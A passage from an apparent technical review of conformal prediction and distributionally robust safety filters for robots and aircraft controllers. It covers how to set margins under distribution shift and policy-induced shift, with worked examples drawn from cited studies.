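Here L is the highest probability density of the calibration errors. If no 1 cm band contains more than 4 per cent of the errors, L is 4 per metre, and with W = 1 cm the bound is 28 percentage points, which is too loose for setting a margin. Xu and colleagues instead try to reduce the distance while training the predictor.

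Aolaritei and colleagues tested their correction on image classifiers with a coverage target of 90 per cent. They added noise to test images and changed between 1 and 5 per cent of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as these changes grew, while the Lévy-Prokhorov and chi-squared corrections kept it at the target. But the theoretical limit on how much the noise could alter the scores was too loose to be useful, so the team chose a smaller value that worked in the tests.

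A third test used photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations. The smallest corrections that restored 90 per cent coverage gave lists of about seven of the 182 possible labels. The team found those corrections by trying a range of values on the test photographs and checking them against the labels, which a deployed filter would not have.

### Monitoring an aircraft

Zhao and colleagues apply the f-divergence correction to requirements written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for how a system should behave over time. Their running example is an F-16 that must stay at or above 60 ft from step 0 to step 105. In STL, each trajectory has a robustness value, which is positive if it satisfies the requirement with room to spare. For the F-16, this value is the lowest altitude minus 60 ft.

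The monitor predicts the rest of the flight and computes the predicted robustness. The nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness. If the predicted robustness exceeds the calibrated margin, the aircraft satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − α. Otherwise, a filter could switch to a backup policy. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the same score and correction for requirements that also have a spatial part.

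In the example, α is 0.2 and there are 2,000 calibration trajectories. Zhao and colleagues added independent noise to every step of one simulated flight, with a standard deviation of 3 ft for calibration and 3.5 ft for deployment. Only the corrected monitor reached the 80 per cent target, and it needed a larger margin than the ordinary monitor.

Small differences accumulate over 106 steps, so the two distributions of whole trajectories are at least 0.46 apart in total variation. This is far more than α, so a bound on the trajectory shift would give an infinite margin. The method works because computing a score from a trajectory cannot increase the distance between the distributions and usually reduces it. It is therefore better to bound the shift in the scores.

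*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) adds a conformal margin to a filter that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16. A learned controller proposes a throttle setting. The filter predicts the airspeed over six steps of 0.1 s, with a margin calibrated for one-step errors, and looks for a setting that meets the airspeed requirement even in the worst case within that margin. In the hardest scenario, the airspeed must stay within 2 per cent of its target for the last five seconds, despite a different aerodynamic model, a limit on the throttle, noise, delays and a sudden change of target.

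In 20 runs of this scenario, the learned controller met the requirement in 60 per cent. Adding a simple filter that only limits how fast the throttle can change raised this to 75 per cent, and the conformal filter raised it to 95 per cent. In a milder scenario, the figures were 90, 95 and 100 per cent. In the hardest scenario, the conformal filter is clearly better than no filter, but it met the requirement in only four more runs than the simple filter. If the two filters were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

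These figures are success rates, and Beirami and Islam do not report how often the margin covered the prediction errors in the harder scenarios. They calibrated it on runs without disturbances, with a miscoverage rate of 30 per cent for each one-step prediction, and mention enlarging it for distribution shift only as an option. They also did not test the same filter with a margin of zero, so the improvement may come from looking ahead rather than from the calibration. With the filter, the airspeed took 6.3 s instead of 2.3 s to settle after an ordinary change of target.

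### Planning with generated errors

A single set of recordings may differ so much from deployment conditions that any valid correction makes the robot too cautious. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce this difference before correcting for what remains. They assume that the robot can observe a quantity that indicates how the environment has changed, such as traffic density. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise in steps, to learn how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. During operation, the robot uses the model to generate new calibration errors for the value it observes, and adds a robust correction for the model's inaccuracy.

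The team tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. The indicator was the obstacles' average sideways speed. Ten test environments had progressively different destinations for the obstacles, and the team used five of them to train the model. With a target of 90 per cent, they compared four ways of setting the margin:

| Calibration errors | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
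| From one fixed environment | None | Frequent safety violations when the robot planned only once |
| Generated for the observed environment | None | Some violations when the robot planned only once |
| Generated for the observed environment | Radius estimated from test data | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |
| Generated for the observed environment | Radius from a theoretical formula | Target coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments |

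Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so the number of collisions is a weak test of the margin. Rahaman and colleagues plot the coverage but do not state how much wider the corrected margins were, so it is unclear how much more cautious the correction made the planner.

The theoretical formula also has a gap, because it bounds only the root-mean-square movement (the 2-Wasserstein distance), while the planner uses the result as an ∞-Wasserstein radius, which is meant to bound the largest movement. If 4 per cent of errors move by 0.5 m and the rest don't move, the root-mean-square movement is 0.1 m, but a margin only 0.1 m wider could miss every error that moved. The good results for this variant are therefore experimental evidence and don't confirm its guarantee.

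Speed could also be a problem. Planning alone took about 42 ms per step, and planning plus generating 500 to 1,000 errors took less than half a second. The team considers this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation's time step is only an eighth of a second. They leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

### Training the predictor to reduce the shift

Margins also stay smaller if the predictor makes similar errors in different environments. Xu and colleagues pursue this approach for a deployment distribution that is an unknown mixture of several training distributions. In the corridor, these might be weekday mornings, evenings and open days. Calibrating a margin for each and using the largest is safe but conservative. If that margin covers at least 95 per cent of errors in every training distribution, it also covers at least 95 per cent in any mixture, since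 coverage in a mixture is a weighted average of coverage in its components.

Xu and colleagues seek a smaller margin by splitting the 1-Wasserstein distance between calibration and deployment errors into two parts. Reweighting by the likelihood ratio removes the part caused by the change in situations, which leaves the part caused by changes in the relation between situation and outcome. They train the predictor to minimise both its prediction error and a penalty on this remaining part. The strength of the penalty sets the balance between stable coverage and small margins.

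The tests used six datasets, one on noise from aircraft wings, three on road traffic and two on the spread of epidemics. Target coverage ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. The method reduced the average difference between actual and target coverage to 3.2 percentage points, and its prediction sets were 37 per cent smaller than those of the worst-case approach. The sets were still larger than those from ordinary or reweighted conformal prediction, because the penalty made the predictor less accurate.

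Reweighting alone gave worse coverage than no correction on traffic data from Seattle. This can happen when the mix of situations and the relation between situation and outcome both change, and their effects on coverage partly cancel. Reweighting corrects only for the first change, so it no longer offsets the second. Applying the likelihood ratio can therefore worsen coverage even when the ratio is known exactly.

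For a safety filter, the 3.2-point figure is less reassuring than it looks. It is an average deviation over many test sets, and it counts coverage above the target as well as below it, so coverage in a particular environment can fall more than 3.2 points below the target. The worst-case margin is larger, but it preserves the coverage guarantee for every mixture of the sources.

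## Where do the ambiguity radius and the likelihood ratio come from?

Every correction for distribution shift requires the engineer to supply a number, such as an ambiguity radius β or a likelihood ratio for each situation. If the radius is too small or the ratio is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

A radius may have to cover two different errors. A finite set of recordings never exactly matches the distribution P that produced it, so a nominal distribution P̂ built from them is slightly wrong even if nothing in the corridor changes. This is sampling error. The deployment distribution Q may also differ from P, which is the shift. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality,

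W(P̂, Q) ≤ W(P̂, P) + W(P, Q)

so the engineer can bound each error separately and add the results. Statistical theory gives a formula for the sampling error but not for the shift.

### Sampling error and the number of dimensions

Sampling error matters most when the filter uses the same recordings to choose an action and to judge its safety. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, describe the resulting "optimizer's curse", in which a decision that looks best on one dataset often disappoints on another, even one from the same distribution. Their remedy is a Wasserstein set around the samples, with a radius large enough for the set to contain P with a chosen confidence. They compare this to a statistical test, where the set contains every distribution that the recordings do not rule out and the radius is the test's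 threshold.

How large the radius must be depends on d, the number of dimensions of the recorded quantity. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that if extreme values are rare enough, the average 1-Wasserstein distance between n independent samples and P shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2) for d = 1 and n^(−1/d) for d above 2. For d above 2 and light tails, they also show that the distance exceeds a small radius β with probability at most C·exp(−c·n·β^d). Setting this equal to a tolerated probability η gives

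β = (log(C/η) / (c·n))^(1/d)

The constants c and C depend on the dimension and on the tails of P, so the engineer rarely knows them.

The uniform distribution on a d-dimensional cube shows that the rate cannot be improved for all distributions. If we divide the cube into n small cubes, with sides proportional to n^(−1/d), and draw n samples, a substantial share of the small cubes will probably be empty. The probability that belongs in an empty cube has to come from samples outside it, and most of it has to move a distance comparable to the small cube's side. The average distance moved is therefore also of order n^(−1/d).

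This is a serious problem for a filter that treats a whole noise sequence as one uncertain quantity. In the obstacle test of Cherenson and colleagues, the noise at each step is four numbers describing errors in the vehicle's acceleration and turning rate. Over 50 steps this gives d = 200, without counting errors in the positions and sizes of the obstacles. Halving the radius then takes 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, times as many recorded sequences. Going from a thousand recordings to a million reduces the radius by only 3.4 per cent.

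It can help to assume that the noise at each step is independent and has the same distribution. The engineer then only has to estimate a four-dimensional distribution, and each run supplies 50 samples of it. The error for the whole sequence is at most 50 times the error for one step, and halving that error takes 16 times as much data. However, the assumption would be wrong for the racing car in the same paper, because its true noise depended on its last five control inputs.

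The ∞-Wasserstein distance has a different problem, which is that a small radius cannot generally cover the sampling error of raw recordings, even when there are many of them. Suppose half the people in a corridor leave by a door on the left and half by a door on the right, 5 m apart. An odd number of recordings can't split equally, so 99 recordings might show 50 people going left and 49 going right. About 0.5 per cent of the probability then has to move from one door to the other to match the true split. This makes the 1-Wasserstein distance about 2.5 cm, but the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the full 5 m, and would still be 5 m with 999,999 recordings. The DRS-gatekeeper's theorem avoids the issue by assuming that the true distribution lies within a known radius of the nominal one.

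Some guarantees need a much smaller radius than these rates suggest. A set that contains P is sufficient for safety, but the filter only needs to avoid underestimating the risk of the actions it might choose. For one fixed action, the failure probability is a single number, and the error of an estimate from n runs is of order n^(−1/2) however many dimensions the noise has. Gao, and separately Blanchet and colleagues, showed that certain guarantees can hold with a radius that shrinks at this faster rate. These guarantees require conditions on the losses and the range of decisions, and they cover only sampling error. A filter with such a small radius has almost no protection against a shift.

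Measuring the shift on conformal scores avoids the dimension problem, because each trajectory has a single score. Halving the sampling error of a 1-Wasserstein distance between score distributions takes only about four times as much data.

### Why calibration data cannot bound a shift

Rahaman and colleagues state that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. For example, two corridors may have identical pedestrian traffic on weekday mornings until a café opens in one of them, while the other never changes. Recordings made before the opening have the same distribution in both corridors, so any formula that computes a radius from them gives the same range of values for both. A radius large enough for the corridor with the café is needlessly large for the unchanged one. Since the café could send people anywhere, no finite radius is sure to be large enough.

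Choosing the radius by ordinary cross-validation accounts only for sampling error. The engineer would split the recordings at random, build the filter on one part and choose the smallest radius that works on the other, but both parts would come from the same weekday mornings. Holding out whole days or whole corridors is better, because the differences between them include real changes.

### Sources of a radius for the shift

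For some shifts, an engineer can derive a limit from physics or from a part's specification. If a mounting lets a sensor move by at most 1 cm, the ∞-Wasserstein radius is about 1 cm. For a noise sequence, the engineer must convert the tolerances of individual values into a distance for the whole sequence. If each of 200 values can be off by 0.01, the Euclidean distance can reach 0.01 × √200, or about 0.14, so a radius of 0.01 would be far too small. The conversion also depends on the units chosen for each value.

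Recordings from several environments provide evidence about how much conditions vary. Suppose the engineer builds a nominal distribution from separate data and measures its distance from the distribution in each of 19 other corridors. If those corridors and the next one are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to whole environments, and the next corridor's distance is at most the largest of the 19 with probability at least 95 per cent. If the engineer uses that largest distance as the radius and calibrates the filter's margin for a miscoverage rate of 5 per cent within it, the total probability of exceeding the margin is at most 10 per cent. This calculation ignores errors in the measured distances. It also assumes the next corridor resembles a random draw from the same collection, so it would not cover the first hospital corridor after 19 in offices.

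Rahaman and colleagues use observed conditions to choose the relevant environments. If the robot has no data for the current traffic density, for example, their method estimates the radius from the pooled data of recorded environments with the closest densities. In their simulation, the generated errors matched the real ones best when the generator received the correct value of the indicator. But four of the five held-out environments lay between two training environments, so the test provides little evidence about conditions beyond the recorded range.

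The engineer may also have a few deployment cases with known outcomes. The measured distance between these and the calibration cases has sampling error. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the true 1-Wasserstein distance by adding several terms to the measured one. If errors cannot exceed 1 m, the term that allows for an unlucky deployment sample is 0.27 m for 20 deployment cases at 95 per cent confidence, almost as large as the original margin of 0.30 m. With 500 cases it is about 0.05 m. The bound also contains constants whose values the theorem does not give.

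Deployment cases are often more useful for direct calibration than for estimating a radius. A finite conformal margin needs only 19 cases with α = 0.05, and 999 with α = 0.001. In the second case, estimating a total variation radius would take more data than recalibrating, because the radius would have to be below 0.001. Even if no new kind of error appeared in the sample, the engineer would need about 3,000 cases to be 95 per cent confident that the probability of one was below 0.001. A shift that affects every case by a similar amount, such as a slipped sensor, is easier to estimate from a small sample.

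Using a theoretical bound on a generative model's error still requires deployment data. The formula that Rahaman and colleagues use takes as input the diffusion model's average error in predicting noise, which they measure on held-out data from the deployment environment. If there are none, they again substitute data from the nearest environments. The bound also grows exponentially with constants that describe how sharply the diffusion process can change, so poor estimates of those constants can make the radius far too large or too small.

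### Tuning and the price of a larger radius

If the radius is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a tuning parameter that trades performance against robustness. They note that this is common in distributionally robust control. In their obstacle test with a tolerated failure probability of 5 per cent, four radii gave these results over 25 starting states:

| Ambiguity radius | Safe and feasible runs | Average time to goal | Time under backup policy |
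|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 7.52 s | 21% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 7.53 s | 20% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 7.64 s | 21% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 10.11 s | 33% |

Raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.1 added only 0.12 s to the average journey. Raising it to 0.5 added almost 2.5 s more, an increase of about a third, and the vehicle spent much more time under its backup policy. An engineer who saw only the first three rows might conclude that robustness barely slows the vehicle.

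The safety column is less informative. The difference between 92 and 96 per cent is one run. In the team's separate test of different failure tolerances, 88 per cent of runs were safe with the same radius of 0.01 and tolerance of 5 per cent. Two tests with the same settings therefore differed by as much as the best and worst rows of this table.

The table also does not isolate the effect of the stricter threshold. The team created each nominal distribution by shifting the true noise by the radius, so the filter with a radius of 0.5 not only required more clearance but also simulated with a less accurate noise model. Either difference could have slowed the vehicle.

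A tuned radius gives the engineer a working filter but no stated probability that the true distribution is in the set. The evidence for safety comes from the tuning runs, which may be few. For example, 25 runs without a failure are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of 11 per cent. If the engineer tried several radii and kept the best, the failure rate could be even higher, because the best one may have succeeded by luck. New runs with the chosen radius avoid this selection effect, but their results apply only to the conditions tested.

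### Which shifts each distance covers

A radius is meaningful only for a specified distance, because the same shift can be small in one distance and huge in another. Suppose weekday prediction errors never exceed 0.9 m. Then a delivery company starts to use the corridor, and its couriers on scooters make up 1 per cent of the people the robot meets. The prediction error is 3 m for every courier, and nothing else changes.

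To turn the old error distribution into the new one, 1 per cent of the probability has to move at least 2.1 m. The new distribution therefore lies outside every ∞-Wasserstein set with a radius below 2.1 m. This would still be true if one person in a million were a courier, since the ∞-Wasserstein distance does not depend on how much probability moves. By contrast, the total variation distance is 0.01, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is at most 0.03 m.

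The choice affects the margin as well. With the engineer's 99 recordings and a target of 95 per cent, the corrections for a known radius give these margins:

| Distance | Radius that includes the couriers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.34 m |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.03 m | 1.55 m |
| ∞-Wasserstein | at least 2.1 m | at least 2.40 m |

The total variation margin is the smallest because it covers none of the couriers. It allows for 1 per cent of errors that would exceed any practical margin and for at most another 4 per cent that exceed this one, so average coverage is still 95 per cent. If an accident with a scooter is worse than one with a pedestrian, the engineer should treat couriers as a separate group instead of relying on the average.

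The DRS-gatekeeper has the opposite weakness. Its ∞-Wasserstein set handles a small error in every noise sequence, but its theorem does not cover a rare new hazard such as a strong gust of wind. The decomposition that Aolaritei and colleagues prove for Lévy-Prokhorov sets suggests a partial remedy. If the engineer can bound the probability of such hazards by ρ per simulated run, the filter can add ρ to its upper bound on the failure probability. With a tolerated failure probability of 10 per cent and a backup policy that fails 5 per cent of the time, ρ = 0.01 lowers the limit for the simulated runs from 5.3 to 4.3 per cent. If the tolerance is 0.1 per cent, a hazard probability of 1 per cent already exceeds it, and the filter can certify nothing.

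The radius may also be easier to set for one distance than for another. When Aolaritei and colleagues corrupted a known fraction of image labels, they could use that fraction as ρ. For the chi-squared correction, they had to tune the radius separately for each combination of noise and corrupted labels. They found it hard to identify the smallest sufficient value because coverage was very sensitive to the radius.

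Xu and colleagues compared how well different distances between calibration and test scores tracked the actual change in coverage. The rank correlation for the 1-Wasserstein distance ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across their six datasets. It was higher than the correlation for total variation on five datasets and for the Kullback–Leibler divergence on all six. However, they averaged the change in coverage over targets from 10 to 90 per cent. A safety filter depends on the largest few errors, where the ordering of the distances might differ.

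### Estimating a likelihood ratio

Like the radius, the likelihood ratio requires information about deployment. Its advantage is that the engineer needs to know only the situations in which the robot will operate, not the prediction errors there. For example, somebody can count the children arriving at an open day.

The calibration side of the ratio can still be very uncertain. Suppose the engineer knows that 15 per cent of open-day visitors are children and estimates the weekday share of children from 5 in 99 recordings. The estimated ratio is about 3, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the weekday share runs from about 1.7 to 11.4 per cent, so the true ratio could be from 1.3 to 9. For a new adult, these extremes give margins of 0.34 and 0.90 m. For a new child, a ratio of 9 gives an infinite margin.

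For continuous quantities such as position and speed, the engineer cannot count cases in each situation. Xu and colleagues instead use kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded point with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps together. They estimate one density for the calibration inputs and another for the test inputs, then divide the test density by the calibration density. Where calibration data are sparse, the calibration density is close to zero, and a small error in it can change the ratio greatly. The method also needs a representative sample of deployment inputs before it can set the first margin, and a robot entering a new building does not have one.

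Another common method is to train a classifier to tell calibration situations from deployment situations. If the training set contains equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a situation a 75 per cent probability of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. This avoids estimating two densities, but the classifier may pick up differences unrelated to prediction errors. If all the calibration recordings show winter coats and none of the deployment recordings do, a perfect classifier gives every calibration recording a weight of zero, so the margin is infinite.

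The engineer can leave coats out of the description of a situation, which also reduces the number of dimensions. But leaving out too much breaks the assumption of covariate shift. If the description includes speed but not height, a child and an adult walking at the same speed have the same description. When the proportion of children rises, the errors at that speed grow, and reweighting by speed alone does not correct for this.

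An error in the ratio has a limited effect on coverage. Reweighting with a wrong ratio r̂ gives a valid margin for a different deployment distribution, the one for which r̂ would have been correct. If the engineer estimates r̂ from separate data and scales it to average 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage under the true deployment distribution is lower by at most the total variation distance between the two:

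loss of coverage ≤ ½ · average of |r̂(x) − r(x)| under the calibration distribution

If the engineer expects children to make up 10 per cent of open-day visitors but the true share is 15 per cent, the estimated ratio for a child is 2 instead of 3, and coverage can fall by at most 5 percentage points. The engineer could add this possible loss to the target as a total variation radius. But with α = 0.05, a radius of 0.05 already makes the margin infinite, so the estimated share must be less than 5 percentage points from the true share, even if the relation between situations and errors has not changed.

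## What if the filter's own interventions change the data?

The corrections for a bounded or known shift treat the shift as fixed, so the engineer can find a radius or a likelihood ratio first and then compute the margin. This order does not work for policy-induced shift, because the shift depends on the margin. If the engineer raises the corridor robot's margin from 0.30 to 0.55 m, more people may cut across its path. The prediction errors would then grow, and even 0.55 m might be too little.

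Changing the margin changes the policy, which is the rule the controller and filter together use to choose an action in each situation. The calibration runs come from the old policy and the next run comes from the new one, so they are not exchangeable, even if the building, the people and the robot stay the same.

A larger margin can make the errors larger or smaller. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found both effects in the experiments for their 2026 paper on barrier filters. Their simulated quadcopter brakes and turns more sharply when the margin is large, and its model ignores the damping that matters in such manoeuvres, so the errors grow. In their simulated maze, the model is least accurate close to obstacles, and a larger margin keeps the robot away from them, so the errors shrink.

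### A margin that makes every run unsafe

The same paper gives an example simple enough to work through by hand. The state is a single number x, and the system is safe while x is at least zero, so the barrier function is h(x) = x. According to the model, x changes at a rate equal to the control input u. The true rate is

dx/dt = −(1 + x) · u

A positive input therefore lowers x, although the model predicts that it raises x. The model error has magnitude (2 + x)·|u|, which grows with |u|.

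For calibration, the engineer applies a constant input of −0.3 for two seconds, from starting states spread evenly between 0 and 1. Since x rises throughout, every run is safe. The error is largest at the end of a run, where it ranges from 0.85 for a start at 0 to 1.39 for a start at 1. With α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th percentile of these values:

r = 0.3 × (1 + 1.9 × e^0.6) ≈ 1.34

With γ = 0.5, the barrier inequality becomes u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34. The proposed input of −0.3 violates it for every x between 0 and 1, so the filter replaces it with the smallest input that satisfies it, 1.34 − 0.5x. In the model, this input moves the system away from the edge of the safe set, but it pushes the real system over the edge within 0.33 s from x = 0.5 and within 0.63 s from x = 1.

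| | Calibration runs | Runs with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Control input at the start | −0.3 | 0.84 to 1.34 |
| Direction of movement | Away from the edge | Towards the edge |
| Largest model error in a run | 0.85 to 1.39 | 2.68 to 2.73 |
| Safe runs | All | None |

More calibration data would not help, because 1.34 is already the exact percentile. Recalibrating on runs with the filter makes the problem worse. At the edge of the safe set, the filter's input equals the margin and the error is twice the input, so each recalibration at least doubles the margin. With no margin, the filter would never apply a positive input, and every run would stay safe.

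The example is extreme because the model has the effect of the control backwards, which an engineer would probably notice on the first test drive. But the mechanism does not depend on that mistake. It arises because the calibration runs contained only small inputs, the error grows with the input, and the margin made the filter apply large inputs. Hsu and Tsukamoto compute the margin of their barrier filter the same way.

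### Carrying the guarantee over to the next policy

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' remedy is to change the margin in episodes. During an episode the margin stays fixed while the engineer records fresh runs and computes a conformal threshold q from their errors. This threshold is valid for the policy that produced the runs. To extend it to the next policy, the team uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 for data that an adversary may alter by a limited amount. Here, the alteration is the change of policy:

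1. Under the old policy, the largest model error in a run is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. From the same starting state, the new policy can raise this error by at most some amount M.
3. Whenever the old error is at most q, the new error is therefore at most q + M, so a margin of q + M covers the new error with probability at least 1 − α.

Step 2 compares two runs that differ only in their policy. The comparison applies to the next episode only if the starting states come from the same distribution every time. In the team's systems, the starting state is also the only source of randomness. The guarantee covers only policy-induced shift, so a worn motor or a new floor surface could still invalidate it.

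The allowance M is the product of two sensitivities and the change in margin. One sensitivity limits how much the control input can change, in any state, when the margin changes by one unit. The other limits how much the largest error in a run can change when the control input changes by one unit. If κ is their product, the new margin must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|

The new margin appears on both sides, but for κ below 1 the smallest solution has a simple form:

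r_new = (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ) if q is below r_old

r_new = (q − κ · r_old)/(1 − κ) otherwise

If the old margin was wider than necessary, the new one lies between q and the old margin. If the old margin was too small, the new one must exceed q, because enlarging the margin may also enlarge the errors. When κ is 1 or more, each unit added to the margin can add at least a unit to the error, so no increase is guaranteed to make an inadequate margin large enough. In the worked example, κ is at least 3 and the threshold always exceeds the old margin, so no new margin satisfies the inequality, and an engineer who knew κ would not deploy the filter.

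Repeated updates should lead to a margin r* that matches the errors it causes, which means that a filter with margin r* produces errors whose 1 − α quantile is r*. Each update multiplies the distance from r* by at most

2κ/(1 − κ)

and adds an amount for sampling error. The 2κ arises because the quantile can move by κ times the distance, and the allowance can add as much again. The factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. At κ = 0.3 it is 0.86, and the final margin can still be off by up to ten times the largest sampling error in q. At κ = 0.5 the factor is 2, so the theorem no longer promises convergence. The guarantee for each episode does not need convergence. It needs only a correct value of κ and a margin that satisfies the inequality.

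The guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ for the calibration set actually recorded, which requires a stricter rank. With 200 runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st. This confidence applies to one episode at a time. Over 20 episodes, the allowed 5 per cent chances of failure add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no guarantee that all 20 margins are valid. For 95 per cent confidence in all of them, δ would have to be 0.25 per cent, and the formula would need at least 300 runs per episode to give a threshold.

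### The maze test

The maze contains 17 circular obstacles, and a robot has to pass between them to a goal. Close to an obstacle, the robot's true motion deviates from the commanded direction by an angle of 10 to 32 degrees, depending on the obstacle. The effect fades with distance, and the model omits it. The team ran 20 episodes with κ = 0.3, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs, and a coverage target of 90 per cent. The last episode gave these results:

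| Method | Margin | Coverage of the model error | Collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate naively, using q as the next margin | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Robust update rule | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The first few thresholds show the feedback. Runs without a margin gave a threshold of about 2.75, which became the first margin. The model is more accurate farther from the obstacles, and this margin kept the robot there, so the next threshold was only 2.246. If the filter keeps 2.246 as its margin permanently, the robot gets closer again and the error exceeds the margin in a third of the runs. The robust rule gives (2.246 + 0.3 × 2.75)/1.3, or about 2.36, already close to the 2.38 at which the margin settled.

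It is harder to explain why naive recalibration ended up below the robust rule, because once the margin stops changing, the allowance is zero and both rules set the margin to q. One likely cause is that the robust rule raises the margin more readily than it lowers it. With κ = 0.3, it raises a margin that is too small by 1.43 times the shortfall, but lowers one that is too large by only 0.77 times the excess. Sampling noise therefore keeps the margin slightly above the average threshold. The errors vary so little between runs that a 2 per cent increase in the margin could account for much of the difference.

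None of the three margins led to a collision in 500 runs, but without a margin only 26.2 per cent of runs were safe. An error larger than the margin does no harm if the robot is far from any obstacle or if the error pushes it away from one. So the maze test is good evidence that the robust rule restores coverage, but no evidence that it prevents accidents a single calibration would have allowed.

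Two further tests show how much the size of the feedback varies. In one, a controller had to balance an inverted pendulum using a Lyapunov function, the counterpart of a barrier function for bringing a system to rest at a target. All three methods gave margins between 0.527 and 0.528 and covered at least 98 per cent of errors, so one calibration was enough. In the other, the quadcopter had to fly between columns. With the starting margin of 2 it tried to go round the whole course, and with the margin of 0.671 from a single calibration it got stuck partway. The robust rule shrank the margin enough for the quadcopter to reach the goal, so the benefit was better performance rather than fewer collisions.

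### How large is κ?

Everything in the method depends on κ, and the formula for it is very pessimistic. It imagines two runs that start together under slightly different policies. At every moment the difference between the policies pushes the runs apart, and the gap already present grows at a rate of up to Λ. After time T, the gap can be proportional to

(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ

The rate Λ combines Lipschitz constants for how the true dynamics and the control input change with the state. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound grows exponentially with the horizon and can be conservative for long runs.

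The maze shows how conservative the formula is. The robot's planner sets its velocity to 0.6 times its displacement from the goal, so Λ is at least 0.6. Over the 12-second horizon, the expression above is then more than 2,000, and the formula would put κ in the hundreds. The planner pulls both runs towards the same goal, which shrinks the gap between them, but the formula doesn't account for this because a Lipschitz constant measures only the size of an effect, not its direction.

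The team instead set κ to 0.3 in the maze, 0.8 for the pendulum and 0.6 for the quadcopter, and does not derive these values. The maze value is plausible, because the threshold changed by about 0.5 when the margin rose from 0 to 2.75, an average of 0.18 per unit of margin. But the theorem needs a limit that holds for every starting state and every pair of margins, and the errors may change much faster than this average over part of the range. The other two values exceed 1/3, so the convergence theorem does not apply to those tests, although the margins settled in practice.

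Under the paper's method, the engineer can also estimate the sensitivity from data, with some loss of confidence. This is reasonable if the errors change gradually, but data from earlier policies cannot rule out an abrupt change under the next one. Obstacles make such changes likely. A robot that can only just pass on the left of a pillar may switch to the right when the margin grows by a millimetre. Its control input then jumps, and no finite κ describes the change.

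### People who react

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first developed the update rule for robots moving among people, like the one in the corridor, in their 2025 paper on planning among interacting agents. The score is the largest error in the predicted positions of the other agents, and κ is an upper limit on how much a change in the robot's plan can alter their movements. The method needs a starting margin already known to be safe, and the team suggests choosing one large enough for any policy the robot might follow.

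In their simulation, a car has to pass a pedestrian who moves away from it, and they deliberately use a predictor that ignores this reaction. The pedestrian's extra speed is 0.1 when the car is 3 units away and 0.5 when it is 1 unit away. With a wide starting margin, the car probably stays so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacts and the recorded prediction errors are small. If the engineer uses those errors to set the next margin, the car drives closer, the pedestrian reacts more strongly, and the errors exceed the new margin.

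The results fit this account. Each episode had 1,000 runs, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Under naive recalibration, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin had stabilised. Calibrating only once gave a margin of about 0.54, and coverage stayed near zero. The robust rule reduced the margin to about 0.78 while keeping coverage at the target. Near-zero coverage reflects prediction errors and does not imply collisions, because a pedestrian who moves away from the car is safer than the predictor expects.

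A second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, had no such collapse, and all the methods were safe in every run. The team attributes this to the other aircraft, which had learned to avoid collisions and behaved almost the same whatever the margin. Strawn and colleagues' indirect check in 2023 also found little interaction among agents with collision-avoidance policies. The robust rule still helped by reducing the margin from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates, whereas a single calibration left it at 1.31 m. Pedestrians who have learned to exploit a robot's caution may react quite differently from these collision-avoiding agents.

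The planning version also assumes that the robot's plan changes smoothly with the margin. The paper proves this for convex planning problems with a unique solution. Keeping a minimum distance from a pedestrian is not a convex constraint, since the car can pass on either side, so the proof does not cover the paper's own test.

### Loosening a threshold in steps

Economists and computer scientists have studied a similar problem under the name of performativity, meaning that a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, start from a threshold so strict that it causes no losses and loosen it step by step. Before each step, they require

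estimated loss + sampling allowance + τ · (size of the step) ≤ α

The estimated loss is the loss at the proposed threshold, computed on data collected under the current one. The last term accounts for how people react to the change. The role of τ is similar to that of κ in the barrier filter.

Suppose the corridor robot has a margin of 1 m and may come too close to somebody on at most 5 per cent of journeys. The engineer considers reducing the margin to 0.80 m. According to recordings made at 1 m, the robot would then come too close on 1 per cent of journeys, with an allowance of 2 percentage points for sampling error. If people's reaction can add at most 1 point for every 10 cm, the 20 cm reduction adds at most 2 points. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 per cent, which just meets the limit. The engineer then records new journeys at 0.80 m before reducing the margin again.

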